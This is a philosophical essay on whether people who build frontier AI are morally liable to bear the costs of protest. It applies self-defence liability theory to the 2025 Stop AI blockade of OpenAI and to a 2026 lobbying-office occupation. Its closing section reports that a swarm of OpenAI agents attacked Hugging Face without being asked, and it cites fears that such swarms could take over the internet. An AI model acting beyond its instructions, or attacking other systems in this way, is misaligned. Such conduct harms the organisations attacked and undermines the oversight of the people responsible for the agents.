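# Are the people who build frontier AI morally liable to bear the costs of protest?

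## What it means to be liable to a cost

Suppose protesters chain the front door of a frontier AI company (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), and an engineer who works there cannot get to her desk until noon. Ordinarily, people who lock someone out of her workplace wrong her. The protesters think this case is different because she helps to build something that may kill a great many people. We need the theory of moral liability to judge whether and how that could make a difference. Philosophers developed this theory mainly to explain when people may use force in self-defence and in war.

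The companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems do what their makers intend, or to stop them if they do not. The protesters fear that humanity will lose control of its own future or, in the worst case, that everyone will die. There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of such an outcome, and people who have spent their careers in the field disagree widely about it. So the engineer may know everything the protesters know and sincerely think they are wrong, and she may be right.

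This uncertainty complicates everything below. Philosophers of self-defence have mostly asked what people may do given the facts (the fact-relative question), and only more recently what they may do given their evidence (the evidence-relative question). The field's standard survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), leaves the second question almost entirely to further reading. Most claims about the engineer therefore concern what may follow if her company's work really does threaten people wrongfully.

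### The definition, and what it leaves out

Most later writers start from the account that the American philosopher Jeff McMahan gave in *Killing in War* (2009). On this account, a person is liable to a harm when inflicting it for the sake of some goal would not wrong that person. Rodin emphasises in *Justifying Harm* (2011) that McMahan thinks nobody is liable to harm except in relation to some good that harming them can achieve. McMahan was writing about killing, but the idea also applies to small burdens, such as a lost morning. The definition in Steel's *Defensive and Remedial Liability* covers any harm, cost or burden that others may impose on you without your consent and without wronging you, where you would normally have a right against it.

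Being liable to harm differs from deserving it. If a person deserves to suffer, that is itself a reason to make her suffer. In *Liability and Necessity*, Frowe explains that harming someone who is merely liable is still bad and can be justified only by what it prevents. Protesters who locked the engineer out to make her suffer for last year's model would need a theory of punishment and an explanation of what gives them the authority to punish her. Liability also differs from blame. In a summary of his book *Killing in War*, McMahan (2011) held that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are morally liable to attack, but that it is often inappropriate to blame them merely for taking part, and that the law should not punish them except for specific war crimes.

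When lawyers call someone liable, they usually mean that a court may order her to pay. Steel uses an example to distinguish moral liability from a duty to compensate. A stranger lets you break his arm so that you can escape a serious harm, although he had no duty to let you. You have not wronged him, and gratitude may require you to offer him something, but forcing you to pay would defeat the point of gratitude. So you can have a duty to compensate him without being liable to be forced to pay. Steel still thinks that compensation and defensive force are closely related, and that much the same facts make an attacker liable to defensive force and a wrongdoer liable to have his assets taken for his victim. The law therefore does not settle whether the engineer is morally liable to bear the costs of a protest. The protesters may have trespassed without wronging her, or wronged her in a way for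 which no court would award compensation.

The most important distinction is between liability and a lesser-evil justification, which permits people to infringe someone's rights to prevent a far greater harm. In one of Rodin's cases, a man kills a villain because that is the only way to save the innocent victim the villain is attacking. In another, a man running to catch a baby at a cliff edge knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. Both men act rightly, but the rescuer owes the bystander some apology or compensation, while the defender owes the villain's estate nothing. The size of the injury cannot explain this difference, because the villain suffered the greater injury. The explanation is that the rescuer infringed the bystander's right not to be knocked down, though for a good reason, whereas the villain no longer had a right against being killed.

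Rodin then supposes that each of the harmed men is a surgeon on whom other lives depend. This does not reduce the villain's liability, but it counts directly against knocking over the bystander. Similarly, if an engineer is liable, the fact that her morning's work would have done somebody some good does not reduce her liability, although it may still be a reason for protesters to leave the door alone.

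Protesters can appeal to either justification, often without noticing which one they are using. Someone who tells the engineer that she has no complaint because she works there is claiming that she is liable. Someone who says "sorry, but the stakes are too high" is claiming a lesser evil, and the apology concedes that she still has a right not to be harmed. The lesser-evil claim is harder to defend because the good achieved must greatly outweigh the harm done. Only the good achieved by blocking one door counts, which may be very little, and not everything the protesters hope for.

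### Losing a right, or counting for less

If the engineer lacks a right that the person in the next building has, the usual explanation is forfeiture: she has lost that right through her own conduct and kept her others. Tadros's *Duty and Liability* presents McMahan's version, on which being liable to attack is the same thing as having forfeited the right not to be attacked in the circumstances. An attacker forfeits only the right not to be attacked in order to avert the threat he is responsible for. If he forfeited more, other people could kill him for fun, or for a good cause unrelated to his attack, without wronging him. Similarly, an engineer who had forfeited her claim to walk into the office that morning would have forfeited it only for the purpose of averting the danger. A rival company that chained the same door to win a contract would still wrong her.

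The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan limits liability further in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* (2016), where she argues that an aggressor forfeits his rights only to people who know that they must use defensive force against him. This is a serious difficulty for AI protesters. They may have good reasons to worry, but it is doubtful that anyone now knows that stopping frontier AI development is necessary to save lives.

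Tadros himself doubts that liability requires forfeiture. High earners are liable to a higher rate of tax, and young citizens in some countries are liable to conscription, though neither group did anything to lose a right. He suggests that the more basic source of liability is an enforceable duty to bear a cost. If a child is drowning and you alone can save her, but only by losing a finger, he thinks that you must, and that others may throw you into the pond if you refuse. On that view, protesters would have to show that the engineer has a duty to give up a morning to reduce the danger, but not that she threatens anybody. The baker across the street might have the same duty, however, so protesters who want to single out AI staff need a further reason that applies to them in particular.

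A third view defines liability without appealing to rights. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, objects that "she has forfeited her right" restates the verdict that we may harm someone without explaining it. He also thinks the rights-based definition is incomplete. If two villains attack an innocent victim who will die unless someone kills both attackers, killing both is permissible, even though two deaths are more than one. The villains' liability must then do more than remove their rights, because it also suspends the ordinary presumption that we should minimize total harm. Oliver therefore treats a person's liability as a reason to give less weight to defensive harms that fall on them, which we consider while deliberating and not merely as a summary of our conclusion.

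The two definitions will usually lead to the same answer, but they raise different questions. Under forfeiture, the question is whether the engineer still has the right to walk in. Under Oliver's view, her lost morning always counts, but at a discount, and one has to argue for why there should be a discount and how large it should be. That seems the more honest way to argue about an employee who plays only a partial role in the danger and has mixed views about it.

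### How much, and whether less would do

Someone who is liable to some harm is not liable to every harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela is about to slap Victoria over some spilled tomato juice, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. Victoria may not use it, although Angela is in the wrong. Narrow proportionality limits the harm people may do to someone who is liable, given the wrong they are averting. Wide proportionality limits the harm they may do to people who are not liable, given the good achieved.

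The limit on harming people who are liable is much looser than the limit on harming bystanders. Suppose Andy attacks Victor, and Victor's only defence is a grenade that will also hurt Billy, who is standing nearby. Victor may do Andy more harm than Andy threatens to do to him, but he may harm Billy only if the good achieved is considerably greater than that harm. It also seems permissible to kill several members of a gang to save one innocent person from them, but impermissible to kill one innocent person except to save many more. A chained door can shut out both liable people and bystanders, so a single blockade may have to meet both limits.

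Suppose the engineer is liable to bear some cost. A lost morning seems clearly proportionate to a threat to everyone's life, but that threat is at most probable. Rodin uses two cases to show how probability affects liability. In the first, your faulty sprinkler is certain to do $100 of damage to my carpet, and I may do $100 of damage to the sprinkler to prevent it. If the chance of damage were only 10 percent, I could presumably do less. In the second, a man is about to play Russian roulette with someone else's head, using a gun with ten chambers and one bullet. The one-in-ten chance does not seem to reduce what a defender may do to him. Rodin concludes that liability scales with probability when money can make good the loss, but that probability works more like a threshold when lives are at stake. If he is right, a protester does not need certainty about AI to justify imposing a small cost.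 With frontier AI, people disagree about how low the probability could be before the roulette intuition no longer holds.

A person is liable to a harm only if it would help avert the threat. This limit matters because, if everyone's life is at stake, proportionality alone would seem to allow protesters to do far worse to an engineer than lock a door. Injuring her would avert nothing, since the company would hire someone else. So even if she is liable to lose a morning's work, that does not make her liable to violence.

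McMahan thinks that the amount of cost a person is liable to depends on how blameworthy she is, so a person with a good excuse is liable to less. The philosopher Jonathan Quong disagrees. He imagines two muggers, one of whom is acting under mild coercion, and finds it odd to suppose that a victim may hit the other one harder. He thinks the importance of the threatened right sets the limit. On his view, a doubtful employee and an enthusiastic one are liable to the same cost, if both are liable.

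Necessity requires that no less harmful means would serve the purpose as well. Many philosophers think you may push an attacker off a ledge and break his leg when your only other escape is a jump that will break your arm. Although a broken leg is the worse injury, they think this is permissible because harm to a liable person counts for less. McMahan similarly holds that a victim should break the arm of the man who threatens her before she does even a smaller injury to a bystander. Chances of success matter too. If killing an attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving your life and breaking his arm has only a 0.1 chance, the possibility of breaking his arm hardly rules out killing him, but it might if the chance were 0.7. A protester can argue that letters and pavement pickets have been tried and have not worked, and a critic can answer that chaining doors has no better record, though neither is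 likely to have precise probabilities.

Philosophers disagree about whether a harm must be necessary for someone to be liable to it. Frowe discusses a case in which a murderer chases his victim to the edge of a cliff without knowing that the victim has a parachute. The victim can jump to safety or shoot the murderer. Everyone agrees that he should jump. Internalists, including McMahan, say that necessity is part of liability, so the murderer is not liable to be shot. It seems to follow that he could claim compensation if the victim shot him, and perhaps that he could shoot back, which is hard to accept. Externalists say that the murderer's actions made him liable, and that shooting him is wrong for a separate reason. They struggle to explain why a person who suffers needless harm has any complaint of his own, especially when he was not to blame for the threat.

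Some positions fall in between. Frowe thinks a defensive harm need not be the gentlest way of averting a threat, but it has to be some way of averting it. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, holds that innocent attackers forfeit only their rights against necessary defence, while culpable ones also forfeit some rights against unnecessary defence. Quong and Joanna Firth hold that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others could easily spare him. That right does little to protect the engineer, because a lost morning is not a serious harm.

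The internalism dispute does affect her, though. Suppose that she would otherwise be liable, and that a picket on the pavement would have worked just as well as the chain. An internalist would say that the protesters wronged her and owe her an apology. An externalist would say that they should not have chained the door, but that they did not wrong her by doing so.

### Who becomes liable

There are three competing accounts of what a person must have done to be liable to a cost. All three start from an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm to people who are not liable to that harm.

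McMahan thinks that a person can be liable because she is responsible for a wrongful threat, even if she is blameless. Suppose a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. His innocent twin, who doesn't know about the escape, breaks down nearby and rings her bell to ask for a phone. She mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. Given her evidence, she is not to blame, but she has chosen to do something that threatens an innocent man. On McMahan's view this makes her liable, so the twin may shoot first, because someone will be harmed and it is fairer for the harm to fall on the person whose choice made it unavoidable. McMahan extends this to some blameless risks, such as careful driving that goes wrong. On his account, the protesters must show that the threat is real and wrongful and that the engineer is responsible for it, but not that she acts in bad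 faith.

Ferzan's test is culpability. In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) holds that an aggressor is liable to defensive killing if he intends to kill purposely, knowingly or recklessly, has no justification or excuse, and leaves the defender no other way to survive. He is also liable if, without justification or excuse, he behaves in a way he knows may make the defender believe all this. A prankster who points a realistic fake gun at a stranger and shouts a threat meets the second condition, although he endangers nobody. The homeowner meets neither. McMahan, commenting on Ferzan's view, stresses that the threatener must actually be culpable, and that a defender's reasonable but mistaken belief that he is culpable is not enough. The usual objection is that the account protects too many people from defensive killing. If the wind blows someone down a well on top of you, and you will die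 unless you vaporise her with a ray gun, she is not culpable, because she is not acting, yet many philosophers think you may fire. Applied to the engineer, Ferzan's test is whether she knowingly runs an unjustified risk with other people's lives and has no excuse. Someone who honestly thinks the danger is negligible is not reckless in this sense, so the result depends largely on what she believes.

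Quong thinks the homeowner is liable because she acts as though the twin had lost his right not to be shot, when he has not. A careful driver who loses control makes no such mistake about other people's rights, because the practice of careful driving is justified and nobody has a right that others refrain from it. Quong therefore agrees with McMahan about the shotgun case, for a different reason, and holds that the driver is not liable. David Clark objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people can also become liable through mistakes about whether they are endangering anyone. For example, a man who fires into a shed that he carelessly assumes is empty has no false view about anybody's rights. Clark adds that Quong's account does not hold a person liable if she wrongly believes that she is doing the lesser evil, since she accepts that her victims have rights and merely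 thinks those rights are outweighed.

Both objections matter more for frontier AI than for most subjects. An engineer who thinks the models are harmless resembles the man at the shed. One who thinks the chance of curing diseases is worth the danger resembles Clark's second figure. If Clark reads Quong correctly, neither engineer would be liable on Quong's account, and most of the staff may well fit one of these two descriptions. Quong's defenders would have to show that building such systems without the consent of those at risk treats people as if they had no right against it, and that the work is not a justified practice like driving.

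### From war to the office door

This theory was developed for cases of armed violence and war. The philosopher Chong-Ming Lim (2023) applied it to protest in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*. Philosophers usually treat protest as communication, a way for activists to tell their society that something is unjust. Lim points out that this view gives no principled way to say whom activists may burden. On this view, burdening anyone could be justified if it gets the message through, and people with no part in the injustice may be the best audience. But many acts of resistance are also defensive, in that they aim to end or reduce an injustice. Activists who wreck a coal power plant stop its pollution, whatever they communicate. Even a street march can be a defence against exclusion from public debate.

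If protest is defensive, the question is who is liable to bear its costs, and Lim distinguishes two thresholds for liability. The causal threshold concerns what a person contributes to the injustice. Anyone who makes some contribution meets a low causal threshold, but only people who can be singled out as causes meet a high one. The agency threshold concerns how far the person's will is involved. A low one requires only some choice to contribute, while the highest requires that the person be blameworthy, which is close to Ferzan's test. If both thresholds are low, even ordinary citizens may become liable through their everyday conduct, and Lim accepts that result. He does not say where the thresholds should be set. At an AI company, their level determines whether only the people who direct the work are liable or everyone on the payroll is.

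In Lim's view, a liable person forfeits a right against interference without her consent. This is broader than a right against harm, and it suits a case like a locked door well. The interference must aim at reducing the injustice, and it may target only those of her activities that cause the injustice. Lim objects to a protest at an official's home for this second reason. His example of a commuter-train blockade fails at an earlier step, because the passengers are not liable. The interference must also be proportionate and necessary and have a reasonable prospect of success. Like an externalist, Lim treats these last three requirements as separate from the question of who is a legitimate target. If a model is a threat, an engineer's work on it would be a very clear case of an activity that causes the injustice.

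The prospect of success is the weak point, because a morning's delay does almost nothing to a project that takes months. Lim answers a similar worry by arguing that in a genocide it is right to stop a single killing even if the genocide goes on, because the larger wrong consists of individual wrongs, each worth stopping. That answer does not apply easily to AI protests, because the catastrophe protesters fear is not made up of small harms done in each morning's work, so stopping one morning's work rescues no one.

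If the blockade helps at all, it probably does so through its message, by getting the public or the government to act. The engineer could still be liable, since the definition requires only that the cost to her serve the goal of averting the threat. But the protesters would be using her lost morning to reach other people, and some philosophers think a person is liable to smaller costs when others use her in that way than when they simply stop what she is doing.

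## The chained doors at OpenAI and who bore the cost

On 22 February 2025 a small group called Stop AI chained shut the front doors of the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the frontier AI company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, a retired computer science teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, and in August she went to jail for a week. This is the closest any case has come to a public test of whether protesters may impose costs on people who build AI. But the jurors did not have to decide whether the people who build AI were liable to bear such costs, and the blockade probably imposed none on most of those people.

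### The blockade and the trial

Stop AI's members want a permanent international ban on developing AI because they think it will probably lead to human extinction. They began blocking OpenAI's doors in October 2024, and some already faced charges when they returned in February 2025. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Sam Kirchner, who co-founded the group, announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors, and that Guido Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the handles. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's press release *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), the protesters sat down in front of the doors and OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the officers cited them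 and cut the chain.

Much of what the protesters said that day appealed to self-defence. Reichstadter said that OpenAI was not a legitimate business but a threat to everyone, and he claimed a "right of necessity" to act non-violently against it. Kirchner said nobody can prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever. Members of the group often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who has put the chance that AI of the kind now in development could wipe us out at 20 percent. But they also wanted attention. Reichstadter later said that the blockades had drawn attention around the world and were the reason Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had received a subpoena to testify.

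The February blockade could have achieved little besides attention, because it took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, as KQED noted. The protesters said they were stopping an imminent threat, but little work was going on in the building they locked.

Brooke Jenkins, the District Attorney, said after the verdict that the jury had rejected the notion that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She did not explain what the danger had been. A chained exit can trap people in a fire, which is a serious objection if anyone was inside. Her office's better point is that the protesters were offered the pavement, where they could have said the same things without keeping anyone out. A protest that works through its message has trouble meeting the necessity requirement when protesters could deliver that message less harmfully a few feet away. The protesters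 could answer that a picket on the pavement would not have led to a trial, and that the trial was what got them heard.

They certainly treated the trial that way. Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, and all three readily admitted that they had prevented business operations at OpenAI. They said they were going to court to raise awareness, and Stop AI advertised the trial as the first in which ordinary jurors would hear about the threat of extinction. Kaufmyn was the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Kirchner had missed a hearing in November 2025 and then disappeared. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that the court quashed the subpoena to Altman in December, although Kaufmyn hoped to issue it again.

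Her best-known witness was Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about advanced AI for years. IBTimes UK, in *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026), reported that he testified about how hard it is to guarantee the safety of future systems. He thinks developers should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before they build more capable ones. His testimony supports the claim that the danger is real and unsolved, but it does not address whether chaining a door would reduce that danger. IBTimes UK also noted that researchers who share Kaufmyn's worry do not necessarily endorse her tactics. Kaufmyn said she was surprised, given Russell's testimony, that the jury found her guilty on every count.

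The District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction on 9 June 2026 for four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Judge Michael Begert dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, attributed this to "first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of speech and assembly. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026) reported that she was sentenced to 14 days, of which she would serve seven because of credits for time in custody. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

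Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order at the next court date. Neither IBTimes UK nor NDTV mentioned an appeal against the convictions when Kaufmyn reported to jail on 14 August.

### What the necessity defence asks

Kaufmyn's defence was necessity, which excuses illegal conduct if the defendant did it to prevent a more serious harm. In California the defendant has to show, roughly, that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent, and reasonably believed the act was necessary. The textbook case is a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin. Jurors who excuse the hiker do so because a broken lock is a much smaller evil than a death. They have no reason to consider the owner's conduct, since he did nothing to cause the danger.

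Necessity is therefore the legal counterpart of the lesser-evil justification. If chaining the doors of a bakery had somehow reduced the risk from AI by as much as chaining OpenAI's did, a jury would have had to answer the same questions about the emergency, the alternatives and the balance of harms, even though the baker has nothing to do with AI. In a self-defence case, by contrast, jurors ask what the other person was doing, because the defendant may use force only against someone who poses an unlawful threat.

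A protester who thinks the staff are liable therefore has to defend herself in court under a rule that developed for cases of harm to people who are not liable. Kaufmyn's conviction does not show whether OpenAI's staff had lost any of their rights against the protesters, and an acquittal would not have shown this either. The jurors may have rejected the defence because they saw no emergency, because they thought protesting on the pavement was an adequate alternative, or because they thought locking a closed office prevented nothing. A juror who thought that everyone at OpenAI was behaving appallingly could still have convicted her for any of these reasons.

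Courts have good reason to keep liability out of a case like this. If a trespasser could escape conviction by persuading a jury that the occupants deserved less protection, people in any unpopular line of work would have less secure access to their workplaces, and each protester would begin by judging his own case. But this argument is only about which rules courts should apply.

Outside court, the protesters and their allies mostly talked as if the people running the companies were liable. In Stop AI's notice for the trial, Kirchner claimed a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI and compared its work to murder. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Kaufmyn, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Someone who holds a gun to your head is one of philosophers' clearest examples of a liable person, but Krueger was talking about companies. Kaufmyn blamed "these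 CEOs and AI experts" who know the dangers and carry on, and did not mention the front-desk staff.

### Who bore the costs

A second protest makes a useful comparison because it took place on a working day and affected different staff. On Monday 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the protest with the anti-AI group QuitGPT. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours the police cleared the lobby and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry.

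The table sets out who bore the costs of each protest, as far as the reports allow.

| Who | San Francisco, Saturday 22 February 2025 | Washington, Monday 10 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers and researchers | Little or nothing, since the offices were closed; anyone who came in would have found the front doors chained | Nothing directly |
| Executives | No reported loss on the day; Altman later paid lawyers to fight a subpoena | No reported loss |
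| Policy staff | Nothing reported | Up to two hours of disruption |
| Support staff | Whoever was on duty had to deal with the protesters and the police | Reception and security staff had an occupied lobby |
| Other tenants | No reported loss | Anyone else who needed the lobby during those two hours |
| Police | Attended, cited the protesters, cut the chain | Cleared the lobby and took 13 people to three stations |
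| Protesters | Citations; for Kaufmyn, a trial, seven days in jail, fines or 128 hours of service, and a stay-away order | 13 arrests |

In San Francisco the protesters bore by far the largest costs, and Kaufmyn bore most of those. The next largest probably fell on people with no part in the argument about AI, such as the jurors who gave up days of work to hear the case. It is hard to argue that the blockade greatly wronged OpenAI's engineers, who were mostly at home.

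On a weekday the same chain would have stopped everyone who used that door, because a chain can't stop only the people who are liable. To identify those people, protesters would have to know what each person does for the company and what she believes about the risk. In a shared building, they would also have to know whether she works for the company at all. On McMahan's view, a list of job titles would help somewhat. On Ferzan's view, it would be nearly useless, because two engineers with the same job may believe opposite things about the risk. Even if cleaning an AI company's offices contributes something to its work, it contributes far less than training its models, yet the cleaner and the engineer would both lose the same morning.

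They might not even lose the same amount. A salaried engineer who cannot get in until noon still gets paid and can probably work from home. A cleaner or caterer on an hourly contract may lose wages and cannot do the job anywhere else. So the cost of a blockade may fall most heavily on the people with the least to do with the danger. A Saturday blockade spares most of the staff, but the people working in an office building at the weekend are often guards and cleaners.

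Protesters sitting in a doorway can let the cleaner and the courier through and talk to the others as they arrive. A padlock prevents this. If the staff who build the AI are liable and the support staff are not, a human line is better than a chain, although it takes more protesters and they will make mistakes about whom to let in.

The staff of the Washington office try to influence the government and do not train models. If they are liable, it must be because they help the company avoid rules that would make it safer, or because the lobbying is itself unjust. The students' stated complaints were about jobs, clean drinking water, and elections that they said Big Tech keeps buying. Lim holds that activists may interfere with a person's activities only if those activities cause the injustice. The complaint about elections, if true, fits people who lobby quite well. The complaint about jobs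 fits them badly, and it is doubtful that it describes an injustice at all, since a firm does not normally violate someone's rights by offering a cheaper service that makes his skills less valuable. So the policy staff might be liable to lose two hours to the occupation as a protest against political influence, but not as a protest against unemployment.

OpenAI's staff also bore costs unrelated to the chained doors. On 21 November 2025 the company locked down its offices after threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner. The next day Stop AI said he had assaulted another member, and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. Kirchner said he was no longer associated with the group. The argument that people can be liable to lose a morning's work does not show that anyone is liable to threats like these.

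### An invented blockade, in numbers

An invented example helps show how much depends on liability. Protesters chain the doors of an AI company on a working day, and 800 people lose 3 hours each, or 2,400 hours in total. The catastrophe the protesters fear would kill a million people, who would each lose 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours. Together they would lose about 350 billion hours. If the blockade lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one in a billion, it saves about 350 hours of life on average.

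The blockade therefore takes nearly seven times as many hours as it saves. The protesters could call it proportionate only if an hour of the staff's time counted for less than about a seventh of an hour of a potential victim's life. Oliver thinks liability provides this kind of discount. If the blockade instead makes the catastrophe less likely by one in a hundred million, it saves about 3,500 hours, which is more than the 2,400 it takes, and it is proportionate even if everyone outside the door is as innocent as the baker across the street. It breaks even at a reduction of just under seven in a billion.

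Liability therefore matters most when a protest does very little good. A protester who is confident that her blockade will noticeably reduce the danger can justify it by the size of the benefit, and hardly needs to argue that the engineers have lost any rights. If she admits that a single blockade will change almost nothing, her case depends on the engineers being liable and on their time counting for much less than other people's.

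But the discount applies only to people who are liable, and the protesters cannot sort people at the door. Suppose that 100 of the 800 are guards, cleaners and visitors who are not liable. Their 300 hours count in full, which leaves about 50 of the 350 hours to set against the 2,100 hours lost by everyone else. Those 2,100 hours would then have to count for about a fortieth of their full value. If 120 of the 800 are not liable, they lose 360 hours, and the blockade fails even if everyone else's time counts for nothing.

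The comparison leaves a good deal out, and some of what it leaves out could reverse the result:

- The reduction in risk is a guess, and it could be negative. A blockade that makes worried people look like cranks might make regulation less likely, and then no discount can save it.
- Three hours late for work is not three hours of life lost. If most of the staff open their laptops in a café, the 2,400 hours greatly overstate what they lose. The stress and the intrusion, on the other hand, do not appear in the sum at all.
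- The 350,000 hours include time asleep. Counting only 16 waking hours a day, the blockade that saved about 3,500 hours saves about 2,300, and just fails.
- Wide proportionality asks for more than breaking even, and 3,500 against 2,400 is not much of a margin.
- Some philosophers deny that many small losses add up to something that can outweigh a chance of death, in which case adding up the staff's hours is a mistake from the start.
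- The sum leaves out the costs to the protesters themselves. Kaufmyn's week in jail and 128 hours of service come to 296 hours, but she took that risk voluntarily, so it gives nobody else a complaint.

The number of deaths matters even more. The protesters fear far more than a million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing the risk by less than one in a trillion would be enough to offset the harm the blockade does. Almost any harm would pass that test, which is a reason to distrust the calculation when the stakes are this large and to insist that the protesters show how the blockade would help.

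### Asking everyone to share the burden

So far, burdens on people who are not liable have been treated only as something to minimise. In *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience*, Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim (2023) argue that it can be fair to impose them. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that even a nearly just society will have some unjust laws, which citizens should usually obey provided that the burdens are not too heavy and do not keep falling on the same minority. Lai and Lim reason that if it is fair to ask people to bear the burdens of unjust laws, it is also fair to ask them to bear some of the burden of getting rid of those laws. The disruption that civil disobedience causes is usually much smaller than what the unjust laws already demand. The disobedience must achieve something, but making people aware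 of an injustice can be enough.

On this argument, a protest can justifiably take up a guard's morning at OpenAI even if she isn't liable, because she is doing her share, as she does when she pays taxes. But Rawls's condition about minorities is a problem for Stop AI, which says it blocked OpenAI's doors from October 2024 to February 2025. One disrupted morning might be a fair share of a common burden. If the same guards and cleaners have to deal with every blockade, the burden keeps falling on them and the argument no longer covers them.

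Lai and Lim also think that sharing the burden equally is fair only when nobody in particular is responsible for the injustice. When somebody is, that person should bear most of the burden, and those who are not responsible have a legitimate complaint if activists target them instead. In 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied transport hubs in Australian cities and apologised for the disruption. Another Australian group, Frontline Action on Coal, locked its members to drill rigs and blocked freight trains to obstruct a coal mine, and did not apologise. Lai and Lim think the second protest was better in at least one respect, because it burdened the mining company and its partners rather than commuters, although most people would find the first easier to accept because it was civil and aimed to persuade. They say the same of two activists who burned machinery and pierced valves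 to delay the Dakota Access Pipeline, allegedly causing more than $3 million of damage.

The reasoning is similar to that of the invented blockade. Costs to responsible people count for less, so activists should choose the protest with the lowest total after the discount, even if it does more damage overall. Lai and Lim even suggest that activists may sometimes have to try uncivil methods first, and disrupt the public only if those fail. They claim only that fairness counts in favour of such acts, and leave open whether the acts are justified all things considered.

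By this standard, chaining OpenAI's door is fairer than blocking a bridge, since most of the people it stops at least work for the company. It is less fair than a tactic that burdens only the company. Lai and Lim also count people as responsible for an injustice if they benefit from it while doing nothing to end it. At an AI company, that would include staff who play no part in training models but own valuable shares. Kaufmyn said in June that Stop AI was now turning from company executives towards City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A demonstration outside City Hall burdens bystanders much less than a locked office does, so it needs much less justification.

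The argument for sharing the burden of fighting an injustice is hard to apply to AI because it only works if there is an injustice. Lai and Lim can assume one in their examples, because the evidence that burning coal does serious harm is overwhelming. They write that activists who wrongly believe solar panels damage the environment have no right to destroy solar farms. An OpenAI employee who thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken will say that Stop AI is in the same position as those activists. She is being asked to bear the burden of a campaign against a wrong that she thinks nobody is committing.

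Protesters can reasonably reply that the injustice does not depend on the catastrophe happening. The man in Rodin's roulette case wrongs his victim even if the chamber is empty. If the companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk without their consent, that may be unjust now. But the dispute is then about whether the risk is serious, and the solar farm activists could make the same argument about the panels.

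Agreement from beyond the activists would help the protesters' case, and there is more of it than there was in February 2025. By the time Kaufmyn went to jail, more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Some of them may work in the office whose doors Stop AI chained. Their letter makes it much harder to compare the protesters to people frightened of solar panels. It does not establish that continuing the work is unjust, and many of the signers were still working at those companies.

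## The chief executive who warns of catastrophe and keeps building

The head of a frontier AI company is the strongest candidate for liability. He decides what the company trains and how fast, and most people who have held the job have said publicly that the work could end in catastrophe. Most chief executives therefore can't claim, as an engineer might, to play a small part or to believe the work is safe.

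### What the heads of the companies have said

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had said that January that the bad case is "lights out for all of us", without giving a probability. Hassabis said in a July 2025 interview that the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible, but he declined to give a number because he thought it would imply more precision than anyone has.

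Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both estimated the risk from AI. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Musk said in March 2024 that he roughly agreed with Hinton, and that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. Unlike Musk's figure, Amodei's 25 percent is not an estimate of the risk of extinction, because civilisation could go badly wrong without everyone dying.

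Amodei has written about the danger at far greater length than the others. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted a passage in which he ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees,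 that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access, whatever its rivals did.

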